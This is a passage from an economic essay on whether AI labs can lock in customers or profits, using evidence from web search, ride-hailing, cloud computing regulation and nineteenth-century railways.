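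The best evidence for the commodity view is how much text customers now send to cheap models. Closed models handled roughly 80 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, models from the four leading American labs handled only 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), though their total use was still rising. This is compatible with Nicolas's figure that closed models took 72 percent of the spending in October, because at the prices he gives, that much spending buys about 29 percent of the tokens. So the labs still take most of the money on this marketplace despite having lost most of the volume, but their position is comfortable only while customers have enough work that cheap models can't do adequately.

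### What could make switching harder

If models are this easy to replace, a lab that wants to keep its customers has to make switching harder in some other way. Having to retest and adapt their software already slows companies down when they switch, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Suppose this work costs $50,000 and the better model would save the company $10,000 a month. The switch would pay for itself after five months, so if the company expects its current supplier to catch up in four, it should stay. A company that would save $100,000 a month would recover the cost in about two weeks and should switch. Frequent changes in the leading model can therefore make small customers less likely to switch, while the largest keep switching. This matches the marketplace data, in which frontier models lose share fastest in programming, where the biggest users are.

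Stored memory could have a similar effect on individuals. An assistant with a record of a person's projects, preferences and past conversations is more useful to that person than an equally capable one without it. Switching therefore gets harder the longer someone uses an assistant, unless they can take the memory with them. It is harder still when an AI agent has access to their email, calendar and payment accounts, because they must grant a new agent the same permissions and learn to trust it. Companies face a similar problem when an agent is connected to dozens of internal systems, each with its own security review.

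Bundling can keep customers from looking for an alternative. A business that already pays for Google's office software gets Gemini with it. A rival then has to be enough better than Gemini to justify a separate bill, even if its price is fair.

These barriers don't yet seem high for businesses. Begeek, citing Ramp's data, reports that companies readily change models based on performance, price and restrictions on their data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also argues that switching costs slow customers down but won't stop them from leaving if the gap in price and performance becomes large enough. There is less evidence about consumers, whose purchases these marketplaces don't record.

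Higher switching costs protect every lab's existing customers, so a sharp rise today would tend to preserve a market divided mainly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rather than produce a single winner. It would favour one lab only if that lab were far ahead when customers stopped switching, or if it won most of the customers who had not yet chosen. There may be fewer such customers left, at least among businesses. Spending on AI by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 percent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Two labs could both expand without taking much from each other while the market was growing quickly, but in a slower market each will have to win over customers the other has had time to lock in.

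## Whether user data and network effects protect a leader: evidence from search and other platforms

If each conversation helped improve a lab's model, and this data feedback loop kept the model ahead, the lab would have less need to make switching harder. Many people believe that Google, which handles about 90 percent of the world's searches, came to dominate web search this way. Economists have run good experiments to test whether data are the reason for its dominance.

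### When data give a lasting lead

Data protects a leader only if more of it keeps improving the product for a long time and rivals cannot get similar data elsewhere. If a firm learns all it can from its first million users, any rival that reaches a million users has caught up.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete for the same customers year after year. Part of each product's value doesn't depend on data, and the rest grows with the number of customers the firm has served. Firms may sell below cost to gain data. The winner is the firm whose product would be worth more over time if it served every customer from then on.

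Suppose that the incumbent has learned everything there is to learn, which makes its product worth an extra $10 a year to each customer. A newcomer has no data, but would close a share g of the remaining gap each year if it had the customers. Let d be the value today of a dollar earned next year. By Hagiu and Wright's formula, the newcomer wins only if its product is better in other ways by at least

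10(1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − g))

dollars a year. If d is 0.9, this comes to $1.82 when the newcomer closes half the gap each year, and $5.26 when it closes a tenth. Slow learning protects the incumbent because the newcomer has to subsidise its customers for longer.

A newcomer with no data can also win if it would make better use of data than the incumbent. If its methods would eventually add $13 of value a year, and it closes half of the remaining gap to that level each year, its future learning is worth the equivalent of $10.64 a year, which is more than the incumbent's $10.

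This assumes that the newcomer can attract customers with low prices. If both products have to be free, customers compare them only as they are today, and the newcomer in the example must be better by the full $10. Search engines are free, so a small one can't undercut Google. AI labs charge for much of what they offer, so a lab that is behind can offer discounts at its investors' expense. The same data advantage should therefore protect an AI lab less than it protects a search engine.

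Whether a lead grows depends on how quickly the returns to data fall. Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of the number of records, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A leader with ten times as many records as its rival then has the same lead in quality whether the two have 10 million and 1 million or 10 billion and 1 billion. If both collect the same number of new records, the lagging firm gains more from them, a case Korinek and Vipra take from Gans. But the leader usually collects more records because it has more users.

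Gans (2024) concludes in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that lasting market power in AI depends largely on whether firms can trade data with each other. A firm could sell its data and still keep it, but Gans notes that firms withhold training data because they fear a buyer will displace them.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps learns across users, since every driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A smart thermostat learns one household's habits, which makes it harder for that household to switch but doesn't improve the product for other households. A product that does both can have a network effect even when it is free. Customers know they will find it hard to leave later, so they want to join the product that other people's data will improve the most.

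Competition might also widen a small advantage in data. In a simulation, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found that a slight head start in data led to a large difference in market share. Earlier studies of one firm learning alone had found little benefit from small amounts of extra data. But when firms compete and users choose the one with the better reputation, the weaker firm loses users whose data it needs to improve. The strength of this effect in practice depends on how much data improve the product and how much users care about the improvement, both of which researchers have measured for web search.

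### How much data improve search results

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They ran 5,000 queries, from very common to very rare, through the same algorithm, first with Cliqz's full record of past searches and then with smaller and smaller parts of it, down to 0.1%. For 493 of the queries, human judges graded the results without knowing which search engine they came from.

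For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74 percent of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz's algorithm had already learned from the full set. But it can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. The company announced its closure shortly afterwards.

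A Chinese search engine that borrowed search suggestions from the market leader randomly assigned more than 2.3 million of its users to a version with or without those suggestions (Sen, 2024). Losing the leader's suggestions reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6 percent, according to Klein and colleagues.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied a larger company, Microsoft. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to its search engine, Bing, and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. People may click less on a news story as it ages, whatever the quality of the results, so the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result first. The click rate rose by about half a percentage point each time the number of past searches doubled. They estimate that access to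 Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

Data could seem important for Cliqz and nearly useless for Bing if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of data brings the same improvement. Bing has about 11 percent of the desktop searches that it and Google handle in the United States. Sharing all the data would give it about nine times as much, or just over three doublings. A newcomer with a hundredth of Bing's data would be nearly seven doublings behind Bing. Data can therefore keep a small newcomer out without giving the largest firm much of an advantage over the second largest. In AI, user data would then protect established labs from newcomers better than from each other.

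### Why people stay with Google

If Google's data give it only a small advantage over Bing, something else must explain its market share. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop computer users for an experiment and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 percent used Google for most searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group moved to Bing, so the trouble of changing a setting had kept few of them on Google. The researchers offered most of a second group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users switched. When they had to choose again after the two weeks, without payment, 33 percent of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. They had apparently preferred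 Google partly because they had never tried Bing.

A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent of the Google users accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back, and after two months Bing still had a 46 percent share among them. Of those still using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

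The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to use it, by reversing the order of its results. These users rated the results lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been due to chance, though the true effect might be as large as 9 points. Even so, both steps in the supposed feedback loop look weak in search: more data improve the results only a little, and better results attract few users.

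Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how various changes would affect Google's share of US desktop search, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Everyone also pays attention and can switch at no cost | 75.8% |
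| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |

Google would keep about three quarters of the market even if users were perfectly informed and attentive, because most people prefer it. Defaults and users' lack of experience with Bing account for much of the rest of its share, and its user data for almost none. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's lead by more than half, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they like less, at an average cost of $73 per user per year. The estimates cover only desktop computers, and those for data sharing depend on stronger assumptions than the others.

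### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The case centred on the contracts that made Google the default on phones and browsers, for which it paid about $26 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues note that the ruling also cites Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. The payments make sense if defaults matter more than quality, because people whose phones open Google by default may never try Bing and learn whether they like it.

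In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused the government's requests to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Google may still pay to be the default, but its contracts can't be exclusive. It must also give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on what users search for and click on. A later order limited default contracts to one year.

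Mehta wrote that AI had changed the course of the case, and thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, so Google can't pay a phone maker to shut out ChatGPT. AI companies that plan to compete with Google in search can also apply for the shared data. An OpenAI executive had testified that the company asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and that Google refused.

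Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed in February, which put the remedies before a higher court.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the shared data would hardly help Bing, but Klein and colleagues' results suggest that it would help a small newcomer answer rare queries. But Hagiu and Wright show that the prospect of sharing can leave customers worse off, because a rival that expects to get the leader's data has less reason to win them with low prices now. Google can still outbid others for default placement, so its share of ordinary search may not change much. The ban on exclusive contracts could matter more for AI assistants, because many people haven't yet settled on one.

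The rise of ChatGPT suggests that user data does not fully protect a leader. OpenAI had no record of past searches, yet within three years it used a different technology to build a product that a federal judge treated as a serious threat to Google. In this it resembles the newcomer in Hagiu and Wright's model that wins because it has a better way of learning. OpenAI's request for Google's search results shows that it still lacked something Google had, since a chatbot needs a search index to answer questions about recent news.

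### Social networks and ride-hailing

Social networks have strong network effects because people join to reach their friends, and a rival with better software still lacks those friends. Google launched its own social network, Google+, in 2011 and promoted it to its huge audience, but most people's friends were on Facebook, and Google closed the consumer version in 2019. This protection has limits, though, since Facebook had itself overtaken an earlier leader, MySpace, and TikTok later grew by showing people videos from strangers, so it didn't need their friends to join.

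Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker than those of a social network and lock customers in less. A person who switches to a search engine with less data gets slightly worse results, but would get nothing from moving to an empty social network.

In ride-hailing, the benefit of adding drivers falls quickly as a company grows. Investors expected one company to dominate each city, because passengers want an app with many drivers and drivers want one with many passengers. If drivers are scattered at random, however, the distance to the nearest one falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many drivers halve the wait. If 100 drivers in a district mean a wait of four minutes, 400 mean two minutes and 1,600 mean one. Few passengers would then pay much more to use a leader with 1,600 drivers than a rival with 400, since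 they would save only a minute.

Many drivers also keep two apps open and accept whichever ride pays better, so the leader's drivers are available to its rival too. Passengers can compare prices before they book. Uber and Lyft have shared the US market for more than a decade, though Uber is much larger.

This did not happen everywhere. Uber sold its Chinese business to its rival Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018, after all three had spent heavily on discounts. Each sale left one company far ahead in a market where customers could easily have kept using both. A market that doesn't tip through its users' choices can still end up with one dominant firm if the others run out of money or agree to leave.

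The market for AI models is more like ride-hailing than social networking. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a customer who leaves ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with anyone. A network effect could still develop if people began to share agents, templates and projects that worked with only one lab's system. Common technical standards would prevent this by letting people use them with other labs' systems, just as telephone companies connect calls to each other's customers.

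### Do conversations make better models?

For chatbots, the best evidence against the data feedback loop is that the company with the most users hasn't pulled ahead in quality. ChatGPT has had by far the most users of any independent chatbot since 2022, yet Anthropic, with many fewer consumers, has models that are at least as good. If ordinary conversations improved models much, OpenAI should have had a growing lead.

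Models learn mainly from public text, licensed data, artificial data, and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate, made before GPT-5 came out, that about 70 percent of its training data would be artificial. A lab doesn't need customers to get such data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that developers can get the training data they need from open sources or buy it.

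*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that large technology companies gain power from the data they gather across many connected products, and that competition authorities miss this power because they examine one market at a time. Google has search records, emails, maps and videos, and its AI lab could benefit from all of them even if none gave it a decisive advantage alone. Privacy rules restrict some of these uses. Google also had most of this data before ChatGPT existed and still hasn't left OpenAI and Anthropic behind, so the data can't have been a bigger advantage than those labs' skill and compute.

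Labs can learn only a limited amount from conversations with users, because the conversations rarely show whether an answer was right. A user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. Users' approval can also mislead a lab, since people often like answers that agree with them. The number of conversations is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab can learn from them.

### Why records of agents at work may matter more

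An AI agent that spends a day on a task leaves a more useful record. The record shows each step the agent took, where a person corrected it, and often whether the work succeeded, such as whether a company's software passed its tests after the agent's changes. Public text contains few records like this because people publish their finished work and rarely the mistakes they made along the way.

The work that companies give to agents may also be full of rare cases. An agent that processes insurance claims will handle ordinary ones well after a little practice, but it is harder to prepare for an unusual claim, such as one for a flooded museum. Rare cases were the ones where extra data kept helping Cliqz. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes a similar pattern in medical AI, where developers often have plenty of data overall but too few examples of unusual conditions. If much valuable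 work consists of unusual cases, the lab with the most agents in use could keep learning from cases that its rivals have no chance to see.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) compares robotics firms that learn only from their own machines with firms that draw on a common pool of experience. When each firm keeps its experience to itself, its early machines bring in revenue and also improve its later ones. How much this protects a leader depends on how long additional experience remains useful, and nobody has published a good measurement of that for AI agents.

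The labs seem to value these records. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. But the richest records belong to businesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised not to train on business customers' data by default. A bank, for example, has little reason to let a lab use the bank's records to improve a product that other banks can buy.

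A lab that can't use its customers' records can instead pay experts to write realistic tasks, or have agents practise in a simulated office. This works best for programming, where a computer can check the result quickly and cheaply. It is harder in fields such as law and medicine, where checking takes an expert or the outcome is unclear for years. Records of real work should be worth more in those fields, but hospitals and law firms own many of them and could license them to several labs. Korinek and Vipra expect companies' own data to be valuable for adapting models to particular industries. In that case, some of the profit would go to the customers that hold the data.

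Programming provides early evidence because agents have done the most work there. Anthropic was strong in programming in 2025, and many programmers used its agents. If records of that use had given Anthropic an advantage that others couldn't match, OpenAI should have struggled to win back business customers, but OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also cut its prices in that period, which may have contributed to the growth, so Anthropic may still have had a modest advantage from its records.

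### Habit and defaults in AI

Habit and defaults probably matter more than data for consumer chatbots. Many people who use ChatGPT every day have never spent a week with Claude or Gemini, much as Google's users had not tried Bing. Another lab could match ChatGPT's quality and still gain few of these people, because they wouldn't notice. Habit also grows stronger as an assistant remembers more about its user.

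However, defaults may work against ChatGPT, because some people who find Gemini already on their phone or in their browser will decide it is good enough. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that such exposure can change people's preferences even when asking them to choose does not. A free trial long enough for people to get used to a new assistant could have a similar effect.

Businesses are less likely than consumers to stay with one supplier out of habit, since many have staff who test new models. A single lab is therefore more likely to dominate consumer assistants than model sales to businesses, and it could do so without the best model or the most useful data.

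## What cloud computing shows about lock-in and lasting profits

Businesses almost never change their cloud company, though they may be quick to try a new AI model. AI executives like to compare their industry with cloud computing, as Amodei did when he predicted that three or four labs would share the market at a profit. The comparison is favorable to AI labs because the largest cloud companies have kept their customers and high profits for years. Whether the labs can expect the same depends on where the cloud companies' profits come from.

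### From one firm to three

Amazon created the modern cloud business in 2006, when it began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. Microsoft's rival service, Azure, opened fully in 2010, and Google started renting out general-purpose machines in 2012. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, later said that Amazon Web Services, or AWS, had a seven-year head start on comparable competitors, while the leading AI labs today are only months apart.

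Even with that lead, Amazon did not win the whole market. Its share of worldwide spending fell from over 32 percent in 2021 to just under 30 percent in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), and it has fallen further since.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Sales, Q3 2026 | Operating margin, Q3 2025 | Operating margin, Q3 2026 |
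|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion | 35% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion | not published | not published |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion | 24% | 36% |

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the market shares, which are estimates by the research firm Synergy. The margins are operating profit divided by sales, using figures from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit separately, and Google's figures include its office software.

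A cloud provider can evidently lose market share for five years and still make large profits. Amazon's margin rose while its share fell, and its cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, more than Anthropic's entire revenue.

Google caught up mainly by winning new work, since few customers leave Amazon. Worldwide quarterly cloud spending grew from $107 billion to $168 billion in a year. Synergy's market-share figures imply that Google and Amazon each took about $13 billion of that increase, although Amazon had started with more than twice Google's sales. In a market that doubles every two years, a challenger can grow very large without taking customers from the leader.

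Entering still took a lot of money and patience. Google's cloud lost about $5.6 billion in 2020 and made its first quarterly profit only in 2023. Google's advertising business could cover the losses, and the company already ran huge data centres for its search engine. Microsoft had another advantage, since most large companies already bought its software. Network effects were too weak to keep either company out, because a bank gains little when another bank uses the same cloud.

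Companies with less money or fewer existing customers did worse. Hewlett-Packard closed its public cloud in 2016, and Oracle and Alibaba each have about 4 percent of the world market. The three leaders' combined share has barely moved. It rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and was back at 61 percent in 2026. The AI boom has brought in newcomers such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, but Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of them would struggle to make a profit and that the market would consolidate.

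### What the UK investigation found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has produced the most thorough public study of competition in this market. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025) concluded that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and this spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020.

The CMA treated the UK and the European Economic Area as one market. In basic infrastructure, such as storage and processing, AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of sales, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. In platform services, the tools developers use to build and run programs in the cloud, Microsoft had 20 to 30 percent and AWS 10 to 20 percent. For years, both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return investors require.

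Less than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider each year. At that rate, it would take about 70 years for half of them to leave. Large customers often use more than one cloud but tend to spend most of their money with one provider.

Part of the reason is the egress fee, which a cloud company charges for moving data out. At 5 cents per gigabyte, for example, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000. A company leaving for good pays this once and may hardly notice it, but one that stores its records in one cloud and analyses them in another might pay it every month. The fee can therefore discourage customers from combining clouds more than it discourages them from leaving. The CMA found that it most affects smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data.

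Technical differences are the other main barrier. Each provider has its own interfaces and features, so a program written for AWS may need rewriting to run on Azure. Engineers who know one system may not know the other, and moving data between clouds takes time.

The CMA also examined committed-spend discounts, which a customer gets for promising to buy a minimum amount. These discounts can make it harder for a rival to win part of a customer's business. Suppose a company buys services with a list price of $10 million a year and pays $9 million, because it gets 10 percent off everything for committing to spend at least that much. If it moved $2 million of the work, at list prices, to a rival, it would lose the discount and pay $8 million for the rest. To save the company money, the rival would have to charge less than $1 million, or half the list price. The CMA concluded that rivals could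 still compete profitably against the agreements as providers actually used them, and that the agreements did not harm competition. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits that providers give to attract customers, though it warned that larger credits might do harm in future.

It took a harsher view of Microsoft's software licences. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which they can run on any of the three large clouds. But Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for the software than it charges its own cloud customers. Customers who already own licences usually can't transfer them to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft can therefore use its existing strength in office and server software to win cloud business, even if its cloud is no better.

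The only figure for the possible harm, about £500 million a year, is an illustration. The CMA calculated that UK customers would pay this much extra if prices were 5 percent higher than in a well-functioning market. It did not estimate how far actual prices were above that level, and it found that some prices had risen while others had fallen.

### Why lock-in alone does not explain the profits

Lock-in only partly explains why cloud companies earn so much, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a customer spends $2 million a year, will need a cloud for five years, and would have to pay $1 million to move. Once the customer has settled in, its provider can charge about $200,000 a year more than a rival would before the customer gains by leaving. Over five years, that comes to $1 million, the same as the cost of moving.

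Every provider knows before the customer signs that lock-in will let it charge high prices later. If enough providers want the business, they will raise their opening offers until one gives away $1 million in credits to win the contract. The customer then gets an early bargain followed by years of high prices, and the provider makes no extra profit overall. Lock-in produces lasting profits only if too few firms compete for new customers.

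The CMA traced the high returns mainly to concentration and the cost of entry, and said that switching barriers made the harm worse. A new provider has to build data centres and networks that it can't easily resell, while the largest firms have lower average costs and offer a wider range of services.

The same reasoning applies to AI labs. If they used an assistant's memory or its connections to company systems to make switching harder, each new customer would be worth more, and rival labs would spend more to attract customers. As long as investors fund that spending, higher switching costs will not necessarily make the labs profitable.

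Market shares can also make a market look more competitive than it feels to customers. Synergy's worldwide cloud market shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 1,400, well below the 2,086 for AI models. Yet cloud companies earn far more than AI labs, partly because a customer with all its data at AWS can't make much use of the other providers. The falling index for AI models is therefore weak evidence that the labs' profits will stay low.

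### What regulators have done since

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the authority write binding rules for each company. In March 2026 the board chose a faster and softer approach, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who are switching, for at least 180 days, even if a customer moves only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses together, and to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

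These steps should help companies that use several clouds, but they will do less for a company whose programs rely on features that only AWS offers. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so in May it opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed strategic market status for that software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. The CMA may then take up cloud licensing, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) says the cloud companies could still do more on cloud services themselves.

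The European Union went further on 8 December 2026, when the European Commission named AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts the conduct of the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services on the list. Neither met the law's usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, the Commission instead cited the two companies' strong position over nearly two decades and the technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. It also argued that their heavy investment in AI was reinforcing this position.

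The companies have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. They must let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and must not hinder switching between programs that run on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other rules were written with the cloud in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with cloud services effectively.

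### The ties between cloud companies and AI labs

Cloud companies rent computing power to AI labs, and are often also their shareholders, sales agents and competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission described the early arrangements in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The commission had ordered the companies to provide information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

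In these deals, the cloud companies received stakes in the labs and rights to some of their revenue. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some agreements also gave the investor exclusive rights or a right to be consulted on important decisions.

Such an investment costs a cloud company less than it appears to if the company has compute to spare. Suppose it puts $10 billion into a lab, which spends $8 billion of that on the company's compute. If providing the compute costs 61 cents per dollar of sales, as at AWS, the company earns $3.1 billion on those sales. It has then paid a net $6.9 billion for $10 billion worth of shares, so it can outbid an ordinary investor. It also reports $8 billion of extra sales. When compute is scarce, the company saves nothing, because it could have earned the same $3.1 billion by selling the capacity to someone else.

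Revenue shares affect the labs differently. Press reports have put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20 percent of revenue. Such a payment rises with every sale, so it works like an increase in running costs. A lab that kept 60 cents of each dollar after paying for inference would keep only 40 cents after also paying its partner a 20 percent share.

The FTC's staff worried that these partnerships could leave other labs short of compute and skilled engineers, and make it costly for the partner labs to move to another cloud. A cloud company might also learn confidential details of its partner's technology and business that it could use for its own models. The staff did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

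Exclusive hosting has since become less common. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal instead. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In February 2026 Amazon, already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion on AWS over eight years. Two months later Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped being exclusive, which left OpenAI free to sell its products through any cloud.

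Anthropic has spread its business even more widely, renting computing capacity from all three large cloud companies and from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. This makes it less dependent on any one supplier, though it must pay the cloud companies even for capacity it doesn't use. Most ordinary cloud customers are locked in by their data and programs, but a lab is constrained more by its contracts.

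These ties probably help keep several labs in business. If a single lab won the market, it would buy most of the world's AI compute and could demand low prices. Amazon and Microsoft are therefore better off with at least two strong labs, and each has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company may still favour one partner when chips are short, but it has little reason to want the others to fail.

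Cloud companies also depend on the labs. Anthropic alone spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, though some of the money that labs pay cloud companies originally came from those companies. When the CMA completed its investigation in 2025, AI had not yet changed competition in cloud services much, so the long record of high profits comes mostly from ordinary customers, such as banks and shops. The unusually fast growth of 2026 may depend more on the labs, and could reverse if investors stopped funding them.

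### How well the comparison fits

The comparison supports Amodei on the number of firms. Cloud computing had enormous fixed costs, clear economies of scale and a leader with a head start of several years, but it did not end up with one winner. Rich companies entered late, lost money for a long time and gained large shares because the market kept growing. Frontier AI has similar costs, a faster-growing market and several rich companies that want to be in it. The main reason to expect a different result is that better models might speed up the leader's research and so widen its lead, which AWS had no comparable way to do.

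A cloud company's past spending protects its profits for much longer than a lab's does. A data centre can last for decades and its servers for about five years, so a newcomer has to match many years of investment. A model is out of date within months, although the lab keeps the skill it gained from building it.

Accounting exaggerates this difference somewhat. A cloud company spreads the cost of a data centre over its useful life, whereas a lab generally charges research to the year it is done. This makes the lab's losses look worse while research budgets are growing several-fold a year. But a model's useful life is only about a year, so spreading its cost over that time would not change the losses much. A business can also grow rapidly without losing money. When Amazon first published separate results for AWS, in 2015, the business was growing by almost 50 percent a year and had an operating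 margin of about 17 percent.

Changing AI models is also much easier than changing clouds. Customers on OpenRouter move to new models within weeks, while fewer than one cloud customer in a hundred moves in a year. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cloud figure counts only customers who change provider, and OpenRouter exists to make switching models easy. But the gap is so large that better data probably wouldn't close it.

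Amazon's cloud storage does much the same job as Google's, but the technical details of how customers' programs connect to it tie them to one provider. A customer may therefore stay with Amazon even if a rival's service is better. AI models differ more in what they do well, but most of them accept and return ordinary text, so a customer can often replace one with another. A lab's product differences protect it only as long as its model remains better at something the customer needs.

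Cloud computing is thus good evidence that a market like this can support a few firms, and that those firms can earn high margins for many years. It is weaker evidence that the AI labs will earn such margins, because they lack the cloud firms' long-lived assets and captive customers. Agents that work inside a company's own systems could make customers more captive, but according to the CMA, AWS and Microsoft have both begun to adopt common standards for connecting agents to their clouds.

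The cloud companies might also capture the customers the labs hope to lock in. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argues that customers want AI to run close to their data and programs, most of which are already on AWS. Haranas quotes this as part of Garman's case that AWS can grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. AWS, Azure and Google's cloud each sell models from several labs, so a business can replace Claude with an OpenAI model without moving its data or opening a new account. The business is then tied to its cloud company, and the labs have to compete for each task.

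AI may also weaken the cloud companies' hold on their customers. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce, at least somewhat, the engineering work needed to switch clouds or combine them. If agents could rewrite a company's programs for another cloud in a few weeks, many more customers could threaten to leave, and cloud margins would probably fall. The labs would gain because they sell the agents and are among the largest renters of compute.

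## Whether earlier capital-heavy industries were different

Cloud computing is only twenty years old and has grown the whole time, so it can't show what happens to an industry with enormous fixed costs once growth slows. Railways, telephones, passenger aircraft and computer chips have longer histories. In all four, firms had to spend heavily before they sold anything, and only a few large firms remained in the end. Anyone who thinks AI breaks with earlier capitalism has to explain how it differs from these industries.

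### Railways

As a share of GDP, spending on AI is similar to American railway spending in the 1870s and 1880s. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts AI spending at 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Railway construction averaged about 2.5 percent over those two decades and peaked at nearly 5 percent. The railway network doubled between 1865 and 1872, but many new lines duplicated old ones or crossed thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

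The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental railway. Ahamed estimates that this was equivalent, relative to the world economy, to more than $1 trillion today, which is in the same range as OpenAI's commitments in late 2025. Cooke raised $14 million, used his own bank's deposits to fill part of the gap, and had to close the bank in September 1873. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

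Dobbin (1995) explains in *Railroads* that these failures made competition worse because they left the track in place. A railway line has no other use, so a company that was losing money kept running its trains. Suppose two lines each carry a million tons a year at an operating cost of $1 a ton, and each owes $1 million a year in interest. Both need to charge $2 a ton to break even. If one goes bankrupt and a new owner buys it for a fifth of what it cost to build, borrowing on the same terms, that line breaks even at $1.20. The solvent line can't match this price for long, so it may go bankrupt too, however well it has been managed.

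Railways made up for low prices on routes where they competed by charging more in towns that only one line served. Several important states stopped this practice, and 41 railways failed in Massachusetts between 1870 and 1875. The companies then formed pools, which fixed prices and divided up the traffic, and only ten failed there in the next five years. Pools were legal, but American courts wouldn't enforce their agreements, so any member could break them.

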